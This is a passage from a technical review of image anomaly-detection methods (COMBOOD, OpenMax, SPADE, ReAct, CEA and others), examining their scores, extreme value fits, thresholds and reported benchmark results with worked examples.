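COMBOOD combines two distances. The first, kd, is the nearest-neighbor distance between penultimate activations, after scaling each list of activations to length 1. The second, md, is the regularized Mahalanobis distance on the extremes. The final score adds a term for each:

```
score = −√n · ln(kd) − md²/2 + constant
```

Here n is the number of features, and a higher score means a more normal image. With 512 penultimate activations, √n is 22.6. If kd rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the score falls by 22.6 × ln(0.5/0.3), or 11.6. If md rises from 2 to 6, the score falls by (36 − 4)/2, or 16. A large value of either distance can therefore flag an image as anomalous even when the other is normal.

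Rajasekaran and colleagues give two reasons why the two distances complement each other. Scaling the penultimate activations to length 1 discards their overall size, and the extremes restore some of that information. The extremes also come from every layer, while the penultimate activations come only from the end of the network. The two terms have no adjustable weights, so users don't have to choose any.

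The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of each part and of the combination. The network is a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Trained on | Anomalies | Extremes distance | Nearest neighbors | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 84.77 | 90.64 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.50 | 92.96 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 70.82 | 80.18 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.47 | 82.40 | 85.86 |
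| ImageNet | near | 62.77 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| ImageNet | far | 88.18 | 98.01 | 98.44 |

Nearest neighbors alone beat the extremes in all six rows. Adding the extremes improves detection by 1.7 and 3.5 points on far anomalies for the two CIFAR networks and by about half a point elsewhere, except on near anomalies for CIFAR-100, where it worsens detection by 1.4 points. Because the two parts are weighted equally, a weak signal can make the combination worse than the stronger signal alone.

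The ImageNet rows are not comparable with newer OpenOOD results because they use an older version of the benchmark, which counts iNaturalist as near and handwritten digits as far. The bold type in the CIFAR results is also unreliable. For CIFAR-10, it marks the combination as best on SVHN and Textures, although the extremes alone have higher AUROC on both (99.67% against 99.06% on SVHN, and 96.41% against 95.98% on Textures).

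The improvement over nearest neighbors was statistically significant on most datasets under a McNemar test, which compares two detectors on the images where they disagree. With thousands of test images, even small improvements can be statistically significant.

The extremes contributed more in a case study on scanned documents, which used a ResNet-18. On 500 test images, nearest neighbors made 79 errors and the combination made 39. On the two document datasets, AUROC was about 90.5% for the extremes distance alone, 97.5% for nearest neighbors, and 98.6% for the combination.

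Rajasekaran and colleagues report that COMBOOD takes an average of 5.4 milliseconds per image on ImageNet. This figure assumes that the two distances are computed in parallel and counts only the slower one, so computing them one after the other would take longer.

### Comparing each channel's maximum with its mean

XOOD and COMBOOD ask how large a layer's extremes are. Wan and colleagues ask how far the maximum of each channel stands out from the rest of that channel. Their score uses only the feature maps just before the penultimate layer, after ReLU:

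```
S = average over channels of ( maximum / (mean + 1) )²
```

The paper compares this score to a signal-to-noise ratio, with the maximum as the signal and the mean as the noise. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. A high score marks an image as normal.

In the horse-and-giraffe example, channel A had a maximum of 3.7 and a mean of 0.97, and channel B had a maximum of 2.6 and a mean of 0.59. The squared ratios are 3.54 and 2.68, so S is 3.1. If each map had the same mean but uniform activation, its maximum would equal its mean and S would be 0.19. Softmax confidence and energy could not separate the two images because they depend only on the averages.

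The score is less useful for anomalies that make all activations larger. If every activation in the example were ten times as large, S would rise from 3.1 to 13.1 and the image would look more normal. A detector based on this ratio therefore needs another score to catch unusually strong activations.

Wan and colleagues combine S with existing scores. For energy, they raise the negative energy to a power w, raise S to the power 1 − w, and multiply the results. They choose w by testing on copies of the training data with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, so they need no real anomalies.

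The combination lowered the average FPR95 of energy from 26.6% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.5% to 32.6% on CIFAR-100, both with a DenseNet. The six anomaly sets include the resized LSUN images, which may make these averages look better than they should. The ImageNet tests don't include resized LSUN, and there FPR95 fell from 62.4% to 34.1% with MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. It fell most on Textures, from 58.1% to 11.7%, and least on Places, from 69.4% to 55.2%.

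The ratio is less reliable alone. With a ResNet on ImageNet, it had a better FPR95 than energy (48.8% against 57.5%) but a worse AUROC (82.8% against 87.1%). Combining the two gave an FPR95 of 32.1% and an AUROC of 92.0%.

The gains are small on near anomalies. For a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, adding the ratio lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 50.7% to 44.4% and raised its AUROC from 89.8% to 90.7%.

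The choice of layer matters a great deal. Wan and colleagues computed the ratio at four depths in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Where the ratio comes from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| After the first convolutional layer | 52.0 |
| Before the first intermediate pooling step | 50.5 |
| Before the second intermediate pooling step | 78.4 |
| Before the final pooling step | 92.5 |
| All four multiplied together | 59.0 |

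They explain that early layers detect edges and textures, which normal and anomalous images share. XOOD still benefits from using every layer, possibly because it measures the size of the extremes, which contrast and noise change even in early layers. Berglind and colleagues did not report results for separate layers, so this explanation is a guess.

Wan and colleagues also adapted the score to a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch contributes. These weights add up to 1, so their mean is fixed and only the maximum is informative. Adding the largest weight to the score lowered the FPR95 of energy on ImageNet from 67.4% to 59.9%, a much smaller improvement than in the convolutional networks.

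### Maximum or spread?

A high maximum or a high standard deviation is a sign that a feature map is uneven. Hassan and colleagues tested replacing each channel's mean with either the map's maximum or its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They choose the multiplier, between 0.5 and 3, using noisy copies of normal images.

The table gives the average FPR95 in percent on far anomalies. SCALE and DICE are variants of energy. SCALE enlarges the activations before computing the logits, and DICE drops the less important weights of the last layer.

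| Network and training data | Detector | Channel mean | Maximum | Mean plus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DICE | 30.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SCALE | 24.8 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | Nearest neighbors | 69.1 | 66.7 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | Nearest neighbors | 67.2 | 80.7 | 39.4 |

The maximum is best only in the first row, where the anomalies again include resized LSUN. On the two modern networks, Swin-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network), the maximum helps little or makes detection worse, while the mean plus deviation cuts FPR95 by more than 40%. The pattern is similar for near anomalies on ImageNet, where FPR95 with ConvNeXt-B was 84.1% for the mean, 92.1% for the maximum and 70.6% for the mean plus deviation.

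The two replacements are closely related. Channel A in the horse-and-giraffe example has a standard deviation of 1.16, so its mean plus two standard deviations is 3.3, close to its maximum of 3.7. The standard deviation may vary less from image to image than the maximum, because it depends on every position in the map rather than just one. Hassan and colleagues also tried the median and the entropy of each map, but both often missed more than 95% of the anomalies.

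## Detectors that fit a distribution to the tail

XOOD and COMBOOD use extreme activations without extreme value theory. Other detectors use the theory, or distributions that resemble its limiting distributions, but most apply them to distances. They measure how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images, fit a distribution to the largest distances among normal images, and use it to judge how unusual a new distance is.

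### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which replaces the softmax step so that a classifier can label an input "unknown". *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes OpenMax as the first deep classifier to do this without training on examples of unknown inputs.

OpenMax works on the logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for hammerheads, other sharks, whales and large fish, and leaves the logit for baseballs low. Bendale and Boult assume that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern like this. An anomalous image may get a high hammerhead logit without the rest of the pattern, so its logits lie far from the class average.

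The fitting stage has three steps for each class:

1. Average the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance of each of these images from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

The fitted curve turns a new distance d into an outlier probability F(d), which rises from 0 toward 1 as d grows. For a new image, OpenMax takes the α classes with the highest logits and computes a weight for each:

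```
F(d) = 1 − exp( −((d − τ)/λ)^κ )
wᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F(dᵢ)         (i = 1 for the highest logit)
revised logit = wᵢ · logitᵢ
"unknown" logit = sum of (1 − wᵢ) · logitᵢ
```

Here τ, λ and κ are the fitted shift, scale and shape for the class, and dᵢ is the image's distance from the average of class i. OpenMax then applies softmax to the revised logits together with the "unknown" one. It rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low. (The paper's pseudocode has only the exponential term where F belongs. That would penalize images close to the average, but the text makes clear that F is meant.)

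Suppose an image has a logit of 10 for "baseball", 6 for a second class and 0 for the other 998 classes. Softmax gives "baseball" 94%. Suppose also that α is 10 and the image is so far from both class averages that F is 0.95 for "baseball" and 1 for the second class. The baseball logit falls to 1.45 and the second to 1.2. The total removed, 13.35, becomes the logit for "unknown", which gets 99.8%. If the training images of baseballs had been more varied, the same distance might have given F = 0.05 for "baseball". Its logit would fall only to 9.55, and it would keep 92%.

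Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network that classifies about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They used 80,000 images: 50,000 normal ones, 15,000 photographs from 360 classes that the 2012 edition of ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are computer-generated patterns that people cannot recognize but that networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection.

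The total combines fooling images with ordinary photographs of unseen classes, which are harder to detect. OpenMax often accepts a new class that is a slight variant of a known one, because the two have similar patterns of logits. It can also reject normal images that contain several objects. It rejected a photograph of a lizard with a jeep because the image was too far from the lizard average, but accepted both objects when Bendale and Boult cropped the picture around each.

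OpenMax relies less on extreme value theory than its Weibull fit suggests. The theory models values above a high threshold with the GPD, which matches OpenMax's Weibull only if κ = 1, when both are exponential. The paper's theorem, which states that OpenMax limits the risk of assigning a known class to inputs far from the training data, doesn't depend on the theory either. The proof uses only the fact that F increases with distance, so it would work with any other increasing function.

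### The size of the tail

The fitted curve starts to rise near the smallest distance in the tail, so fitting to more distances gives more normal images a positive outlier probability. When Bendale and Boult increased the tail size, OpenMax rejected more anomalies but also more normal images. Its F-measure, which rewards correct labels on normal images and penalizes wrong labels and accepted anomalies, fell when the tail exceeded 20 distances per class.

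The best tail size depends on the data. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) extends OpenMax by also training the network on synthetic images of unknown classes. On handwritten digits, detection of unknown classes kept improving as the tail size increased to 60, but large tails worked poorly on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols.

*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, states that extreme value theory offers "no principled means of selecting the size of tail for fitting". In practice, engineers choose the size by trial and error. Bendale and Boult suggest tuning the settings on normal images plus a sample of unknown ones, so the result depends partly on which anomalies the engineer has.

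The other settings seem to matter less. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports a parameter search in which varying them at a tail size of 10 changed the summed score by little more than 1%.

A tail of 20 points also allows only a rough estimate of its shape. The formula for the standard error of a GPD's estimated tail index gives about 0.22 for 20 exceedances when the true index is 0, which is too large to distinguish a tail with an upper limit from a heavy one.

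### MetaMax and simpler rivals

In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) fit the Weibull to the logits themselves instead of to distances from class averages. For each class, they pool the logits from its training images, excluding the logit of the correct class, and fit the curve to the highest of these "non-match" logits. A new image keeps its top logit unchanged, while the curves determine how much of the other high logits moves to "unknown".

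One argument for MetaMax is that it has more data for each fit. OpenMax gets one distance from each image, whereas MetaMax gets one value for every wrong class, so with six classes of 5,000 images, each fit uses 25,000 values instead of 5,000. But these values are not independent, since each image contributes five of them, and they do not share one distribution. For photographs of cars, the truck logit is usually higher than the frog logit, so the tail may consist mostly of truck logits.

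Lyu and colleagues tested MetaMax by hiding some classes during training. For the digits, the house numbers and CIFAR-10, they trained on six random classes and used the other four as unknowns. For Tiny ImageNet, they trained on 20 of the 200 classes. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative OpenMax | 98.4 | 89.6 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
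| MetaMax | 99.7 | 97.7 | 93.8 | 84.6 |
| OpenGAN | 99.9 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 90.7 |

OpenGAN, which uses real examples of unknown images to select its model, is better on all four. The table has no row for the original OpenMax, but Lyu and colleagues report that MetaMax had better F-scores than OpenMax on two other kinds of network.

Many fooling images have one very high logit and low values elsewhere. OpenMax rejects these images because they lie far from the class average, but MetaMax keeps their labels because it leaves the top logit unchanged. Lyu and colleagues tested only on unseen classes, where this weakness matters less.

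Both detectors depend on what the network has already computed. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* points out that OpenMax does not improve the network's features. If the network gives a wolf the same logits as a dog, no curve fitted afterwards can separate them. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that a well-trained ordinary classifier with a simple score can match or beat more complex methods, including several newer than OpenMax. OpenMax's lead over softmax on AlexNet may therefore be smaller on a better classifier.

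### Distances to individual training points

The extreme value machine, a classifier from 2018, uses individual training points instead of class averages. For each point, it halves the distances to points of other classes and fits a Weibull-type distribution to the smallest of these values to model the point's margin. A new input counts as known if it probably lies within the margin of at least one training point.

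Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, found several faults in this design:

- The fit assumes that the smallest possible distance between two classes is zero, which is false if the classes are completely separate.
- It uses the distribution for maxima on the k most extreme values, although the theory prescribes the GPD for them. The same objection applies to OpenMax's 20 largest distances.
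- Nothing ties the rejection threshold to a false-alarm rate.
- Classes far from all others get very wide margins.

They consider the last fault the most serious. Suppose three classes sit on a line at 0, 1 and 100. The margin around the class at 1 is 0.5, so an input at 2 counts as unknown. The margin around the class at 100 is 49.5, so an input at 80 counts as known, although it is 20 times as far from its nearest class as the input at 2 is. The distances between known classes don't indicate where unknown ones will appear.

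Their own proposal, the GPD classifier, is the test described earlier. It estimates the tail index of the distances from a new input to the training points, which is near −1/p for a normal input in p dimensions and near 0 for an anomaly. The estimate is the average logarithm of the k smallest distances after each is divided by the (k+1)th smallest. If the three nearest training points are at distances 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the fourth is at 1, the estimate is −0.39. If all four are 5 units further away, it is −0.05.

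The score itself comes from extreme value theory, since the estimate depends on ratios of distances and can rank inputs differently from the nearest-neighbor distance. But the score becomes less informative in high dimensions. If 512 activations varied freely in every direction, a normal input would have an index of −0.002, which is practically 0. Activations usually vary in far fewer directions, and Engelke and colleagues note that the effective number of dimensions determines the index. Even with 20 effective dimensions, normal inputs would have an index of −0.05, the same as the anomaly in the example.

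### SPADE

SPADE, by Atienza and colleagues, scales each image's penultimate activations to length 1 and measures the distance from each training image to its k-th nearest neighbor in the same class. For each class, it then fits a GPD to the distances above a cutoff. Fitting each class separately allows for some being more spread out than others.

A new image has one such distance for every class, and each fit converts its distance into a probability of being extreme. The anomaly score is the smallest of these probabilities, so it is high only if the image is extreme for every class. The abstention rule uses only the distance for the predicted class, and SPADE withholds the prediction if that distance exceeds the level that the fitted distribution gives for a chosen confidence 1 − τ.

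The GPD describes only the distances above the cutoff, so τ, taken literally, is the share of images above the cutoff that SPADE rejects, not the share of all normal images. If 5% of a class's images lie above the cutoff and τ is 5%, SPADE would reject only 0.25% of the class's images. An engineer has to account for the share of images above the cutoff to get the intended false-alarm rate. The paper also misprints the index of exponential tails as 1, though its formulas correctly use 0.

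On ImageNet, SPADE does slightly worse than plain nearest neighbors. These are the AUROC figures in percent for a ResNet:

| Anomalies | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbors | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.5 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| NINCO (near) | 80.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 87.8 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Textures (far) | 82.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 85.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

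Nearest neighbors beat SPADE on four of the five sets, and softmax confidence beats both on three. The CIFAR results are just as close. SPADE beats nearest neighbors by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three comparisons and loses by 0.7 points on far anomalies for CIFAR-100.

Atienza and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbors do better because each of SPADE's fits uses only one class and so has one or two orders of magnitude less data. That is plausible for ImageNet. With about 1,200 training images per class and a cutoff at the top 5%, each fit would use 60 distances, and the standard error of its tail index would be about 0.13.

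SPADE has an advantage when few training images are stored. Atienza and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-100 training set to as little as 1% of its size. SPADE's results stayed stable, while plain nearest neighbors did much worse, especially on near anomalies. An accurate tail fit can hardly be the reason, because 1% of CIFAR-100 is about five images per class, too few to estimate the shape of a tail. SPADE may be more stable because it searches for neighbors within a class. If a plain detector still uses the 50th nearest neighbor when only 500 images remain, that neighbor will usually belong to another class.

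### SPADE's guarantee against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Atienza and colleagues prove that, with high probability, either SPADE abstains on an altered training image or the alteration is larger than a certain minimum.

The proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance. If two images differ by ε, their activations differ by at most Kε. Suppose someone alters a cat photograph by ε so that the network calls it a dog:

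1. If SPADE accepts the altered image, its activations lie within some distance B of the dog images. B is the abstention threshold for dogs.
2. The original cat photograph lies at least a distance A from the dog images, with high probability. A comes from a second extreme value fit, to the smallest distances between cats and dogs.
3. The alteration moved the activations by at most Kε. The distance from the original to the dogs is therefore at most Kε + B.
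4. So A ≤ Kε + B, which means that ε is at least (A − B)/K.

The guarantee is useful only if A is clearly larger than B and K is small. Deep networks can have a very large K, so Atienza and colleagues also prove a version that uses the stretching factor near each training image. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, these local factors were about 14 to 16. For one representative image, the guaranteed minimum alteration was 0.0016 to 0.0018.

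That is less than the smallest change a stored image can have. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, changing one value by one step changes it by 0.0039. Every altered image file therefore exceeds the guaranteed minimum, and the theorem does not rule out any real attack on this network. Its practical value is in showing that a smaller Lipschitz constant would help, and Atienza and colleagues propose training networks to have one.

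Another theorem covers anomalies that someone alters to look normal. SPADE still detects them if the alteration is small enough, but the limit depends on how close unaltered anomalies come to the training images. Computing that limit requires a sample from the anomalous source, which engineers usually lack.

The attack experiments use much larger alterations. The January 2025 preprint tested only the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack that alters the image in a single step. The version published later that year adds PGD, which takes many small steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. It also adds a variant of PGD designed to keep the image close to its nearest neighbor, and so attack the detector as well as the classifier. The table gives AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10.

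| Attack | Size of alteration | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbors | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0001 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 83.2 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| AutoAttack | 0.1 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| PGD against the detector | 0.1 | not listed | 91.1 | 91.6 |

SPADE is ahead of nearest neighbors by at most 0.5 points in these rows. Attacking the detector as well lowers its AUROC by only 0.9 points, but a different attack on the detector might lower it more.

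In the first row, SPADE's AUROC is 85.7% even though an alteration of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step in pixel brightness, which leaves the image practically unchanged. This is probably because such a tiny change succeeds only on images that the network was already close to misclassifying. These images are unusual before anyone alters them, so the detectors may partly be recognizing difficult images rather than attacks.

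### When a fitted tail can change the ranking

Fitting a single distribution to all the data does not change AUROC or FPR95, because the fitted probability rises with distance and so ranks the inputs in the same order. The only exception is when different distances get the same probability, which can lose information. For example, a GPD with a negative index assigns a probability of exactly 1 to every distance beyond its upper limit.

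Fitting each class separately can change how inputs rank. Suppose images of class A lie close together, so that 5% of their neighbor distances exceed 0.20, and the tail beyond that is exponential with scale 0.02. Class B is more spread out, with 5% of distances above 0.50 and a tail scale of 0.10.

| | Image 1, predicted class A | Image 2, predicted class B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.30 | 0.55 |
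| Share of normal images further away, by the fit | 0.03% | 3% |
| Distance divided by the class's 5% level | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The fits rank image 1 as more anomalous than image 2, although image 2 has the larger raw distance. This order is more sensible because image 1's distance is so unusual for its class. Bendale and Boult gave the same reason for fitting every class separately. But dividing each distance by a level that an engineer can read off the sorted training distances, as in the last row, gives the same order without a tail fit.

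Testing whether extreme value theory improves the ranking would require comparing a tail fit with a simple rescaling like this, which neither Bendale and Boult nor Atienza and colleagues did. SPADE differs from the nearest-neighbor detector both by searching within classes and by fitting tails, so the comparison between them does not isolate the effect of tail fitting.

SPADE's largest gain may come from comparing classes. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies, SPADE has an AUROC of 77.3%, against 69.8% for nearest neighbors. Of two methods that don't fit a tail, softmax confidence comes close to SPADE at 76.5% and the Mahalanobis distance does better at 78.0%.

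### Rare anomalies and low false-alarm rates

A fitted tail can help an engineer choose a threshold even if it leaves the ranking unchanged. The usual benchmarks test detectors with a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, which is far too many if anomalies are rare.

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are anomalous and 99,900 are normal. A detector that catches 98% of the anomalies and flags 5% of the normal inputs raises 98 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Lower false-alarm rates change this, even if the detector then misses more anomalies:

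| Normal inputs flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are correct, if it catches 98% | Alarms that are correct, if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49.5% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 83% |

Plain nearest-neighbor detectors can set a threshold without fitting a distribution. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual rule, which sorts the n distances of the training images and, for a false-alarm rate a, uses the one at position n(1 − a) as the threshold. With 10,000 images, 500 distances lie above the threshold for a 5% rate, but only one is expected to lie above the threshold for 0.01%. Engelke and colleagues explain that for rates below 1/(n + 1), the sorted distances alone can no longer guarantee the rate, and one has to extrapolate.

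The GPD does this with a formula. If a share p of normal distances exceeds the cutoff u, and the fit gives scale σ and tail index ξ, the threshold for a false-alarm rate a is:

```
threshold = u + (σ/ξ) · ( (p/a)^ξ − 1 )     if ξ is not 0
threshold = u + σ · ln(p/a)                 if ξ = 0
```

In this example, the cutoff is 5, the scale is 0.8, and 5% of normal distances exceed the cutoff. The target is 1 false alarm in 10,000 normal inputs, so p/a is 0.05/0.0001 = 500. The last column shows what happens if the true index is 0 but the engineer uses the index in the first column.

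| Tail index used | Threshold | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 8.7 | about 5 in 10,000 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 11.9 | about 1 in 110,000 |

With 10,000 normal images there are 500 exceedances, and the standard error of the index is about 0.05. An error of 0.1, about two standard errors, is unusual but not rare. Zhou's sample-size calculation for toxicity scores suggests that a similar amount of data is needed.

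In a real fit, the errors in the scale and the index partly cancel. If the tail is exactly exponential, the fitted threshold gives an actual false-alarm rate between about 1 in 2,800 and 1 in 36,000 in 95% of cases. Using the largest of the 10,000 distances as the threshold gives a rate between about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 400,000. The fit mainly prevents thresholds that are far too high, which would miss anomalies. It is hardly better than the largest distance at preventing excess false alarms.

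Both methods assume that the normal sample is representative, but training images may not be. Because the network has learned from these images, it often places new normal images somewhat further from the stored ones. A threshold based on training distances then causes more false alarms than intended. Setting the threshold on normal images the network has not seen avoids this. A few stray training images with very large distances cause the opposite error by stretching the fitted tail and raising the threshold. Stray images also harm detectors without a tail fit. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that reducing the influence of extreme training features improves distance-based detectors.

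A well-chosen threshold helps only if enough anomalies lie beyond it. Atienza and colleagues report that on ImageNet, when SPADE catches 95% of the anomalies, it also rejects 25% of normal images if the anomalies come from Textures and 46% if they come from OpenImage-O. If 1 input in 1,000 came from Textures, fewer than 1 in 250 of SPADE's alarms at this threshold would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would require a much higher threshold, and SPADE would then miss many of the anomalies, however accurately the GPD described the normal tail.

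## Experiments that clip, count or amplify the largest activations

Fitting a distribution to the tail does not change the network's activations. Researchers have also tried capping the largest activations, adding them to a detector's score, and amplifying an image's activations. Each approach has improved detection on some networks, although capping and amplifying seem like opposites.

### Three changes to the same activations

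Suppose a penultimate layer has five activations, the only logit is their sum, and the activations of normal images rarely exceed 1. Clipping replaces every activation above 1 with 1 before computing the sum. Counting takes the square root of the sum of the squared amounts by which activations exceed 1.1. Amplifying multiplies every activation by exp(r), where r is the sum of all five activations divided by the sum of the two largest.

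| Image | Activations | Logit | Logit after capping | Excess above 1.1 | Logit after amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 32.8 |
| One spike | 3.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| All ten times stronger | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 40 | 5.0 | 15.7 | 328 |
| All ten times weaker | 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.3 |

The logit alone does not separate the spiked image from the normal one, but clipping, counting and amplifying each do. Clipping removes most of the spike, and with counting, the spike becomes evidence of an anomaly. Amplifying favors the normal image because that image's activation is spread over more units, which makes r larger (2.11, against 1.08 for the spiked image).

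The other two images show the limits of these methods. If every activation is ten times stronger, the logit is still at least as high as a normal image's after capping or amplifying, and only counting detects the anomaly. If every activation is weak, the excess is zero, but the low logit is already enough to detect the anomaly.

### Capping: ReAct

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the penultimate activations of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and on plants and animals from iNaturalist. On ImageNet, all units had roughly the same average activation. On iNaturalist, the averages varied much more, and a few units had sharply higher ones. ReAct therefore applies one rule to every penultimate activation before the network computes its logits:

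```
new activation = min(activation, c)
```

The cap c is the 90th percentile of the activations on normal data. The usual score is the energy of the logits computed from the capped activations. The table lists FPR95 for different caps, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Cap at this percentile | c | FPR95 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.4 | 75.1 |
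| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6 | 75.1 |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4 | 74.8 |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4 | 73.8 |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5 | 71.9 |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6 | 67.1 |

The best earlier detector in the comparison, ODIN, had an FPR95 of 56.48%. Sun and colleagues lowered this to 31.43%, which they describe as a reduction of 25.05%. The drop is 25.05 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms.

Capping activations at the 99th percentile already gives about half of the improvement over the plain energy score. This cap changes only about 1% of the activations on normal images and does not reduce accuracy, which is good evidence that a small number of very large activations distort the energy score. Much lower caps remove information the network needs to recognize normal images, making detection worse than with no cap. A cap at the 90th percentile slightly reduces accuracy, but using the original activations to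 classify the images that the detector accepts avoids this loss.

To explain the effect, Sun and colleagues model normal activations as Gaussian values with the negatives set to zero, and anomalous ones as a skewed version with a longer upper tail. A cap cuts more from the longer tail, so it lowers the average anomalous activation more. This larger drop carries over to the logits if the weights of each class add up to a positive number. Adding a constant to every weight can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities. It also raises all the logits by the same amount, which changes the energy, and Sun and colleagues found that this helped detection. Their explanation does not use extreme value theory, and the cap is an ordinary percentile.

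Sun and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the large activations come from batch normalization, which many image networks use. It subtracts a unit's training average from its value and divides by its training spread. These statistics may be wrong for unfamiliar images, which can make the result abnormally large. When Sun and colleagues recomputed the statistics on a batch of anomalous images, the unusual pattern disappeared, and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. This method can't be used as a detector because it requires knowing in advance which images are anomalous.

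Batch normalization cannot fully explain these activation patterns, because Sun and colleagues found similar ones in networks with two other kinds of normalization. ReAct also lowered FPR95 in those networks, by 14.7 and 23.5 points. But Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, found that adding ReAct to the energy score raised FPR95 on VGG-16, an older network, from 54.3% to 67.8% without batch normalization and from 50.5% to 59.0% with it.

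### Is capping the best change?

Xu, Lian and colleagues looked for the function that best widens the gap between the average normal and the average anomalous activation while changing the normal activations as little as possible. For an activation z, the solution is:

```
new activation = z + k · (1 − p_out(z) / p_in(z))
```

Here p_in(z) and p_out(z) measure how common the value z is among normal and anomalous images, and k sets the strength of the change. The function lowers a value by 2k if it is three times as common in anomalous images as in normal ones, and raises it by k/2 if it is half as common. With the two distributions estimated from ImageNet and several anomaly sets, the function lowered very small and very large activations and raised those in between. This agrees with the earlier finding that unfamiliar images can have unusually weak or strong activations.

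Their practical version, variational rectified activation (VRA), sets activations below a lower limit to zero and caps those above an upper limit. They chose the limits using random noise, so it needs no anomalous images, and it lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet to 25.5%. When they estimated p_out from the anomalous test images themselves, the ideal function reached 13.1% using a random 1% of the normal and anomalous images, and 3.5% using all of them. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from not knowing what the anomalies look like, which more normal data would not reveal.

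### Counting: CEA

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that capping may throw away useful information. Their method, CEA (for "capturing extreme activations"), leaves the activations unchanged and adds a second term to any existing anomaly score:

```
excess = √( sum over units of max(activation − τ, 0)² )
new score = old score + λ · excess
```

A higher score means a more anomalous input. The threshold τ is 1.1 times a high percentile of the penultimate-layer activations on normal validation data, the 99.9th for tables of measurements and the 99.999th for images. The weight λ is the average old score on the same data divided by the average excess, ignoring the sign.

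This choice of λ is odd because its formula divides by the average excess on normal data, which τ is meant to keep near zero. Suppose the old score is minus the softmax confidence, with an average of −0.8, and the average excess on normal data is 0.002. Then λ is 400. An excess of only 0.01 adds 4 to a score that otherwise lies between −1 and 0, so almost any visible excess determines whether the input is flagged. Azizmalayeri and colleagues considered using the excess as a trigger, but preferred a sum because a trigger needs its own threshold. With a λ this large, the sum behaves much like a trigger. The formula also divides by zero if no validation activation exceeds τ.

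λ can also be based on very few values. With 5,000 validation images and 64 activations each, only about three of the 320,000 values lie above the 99.999th percentile. Raising the threshold by 10% would leave about a third of those values above it if the tail were exponential, and about a seventh if it were Gaussian. A fitted GPD could account for that difference, but CEA uses the same factor of 1.1 for every network. Its results therefore help show whether extreme activations are a useful signal, but they don't test extreme value theory.

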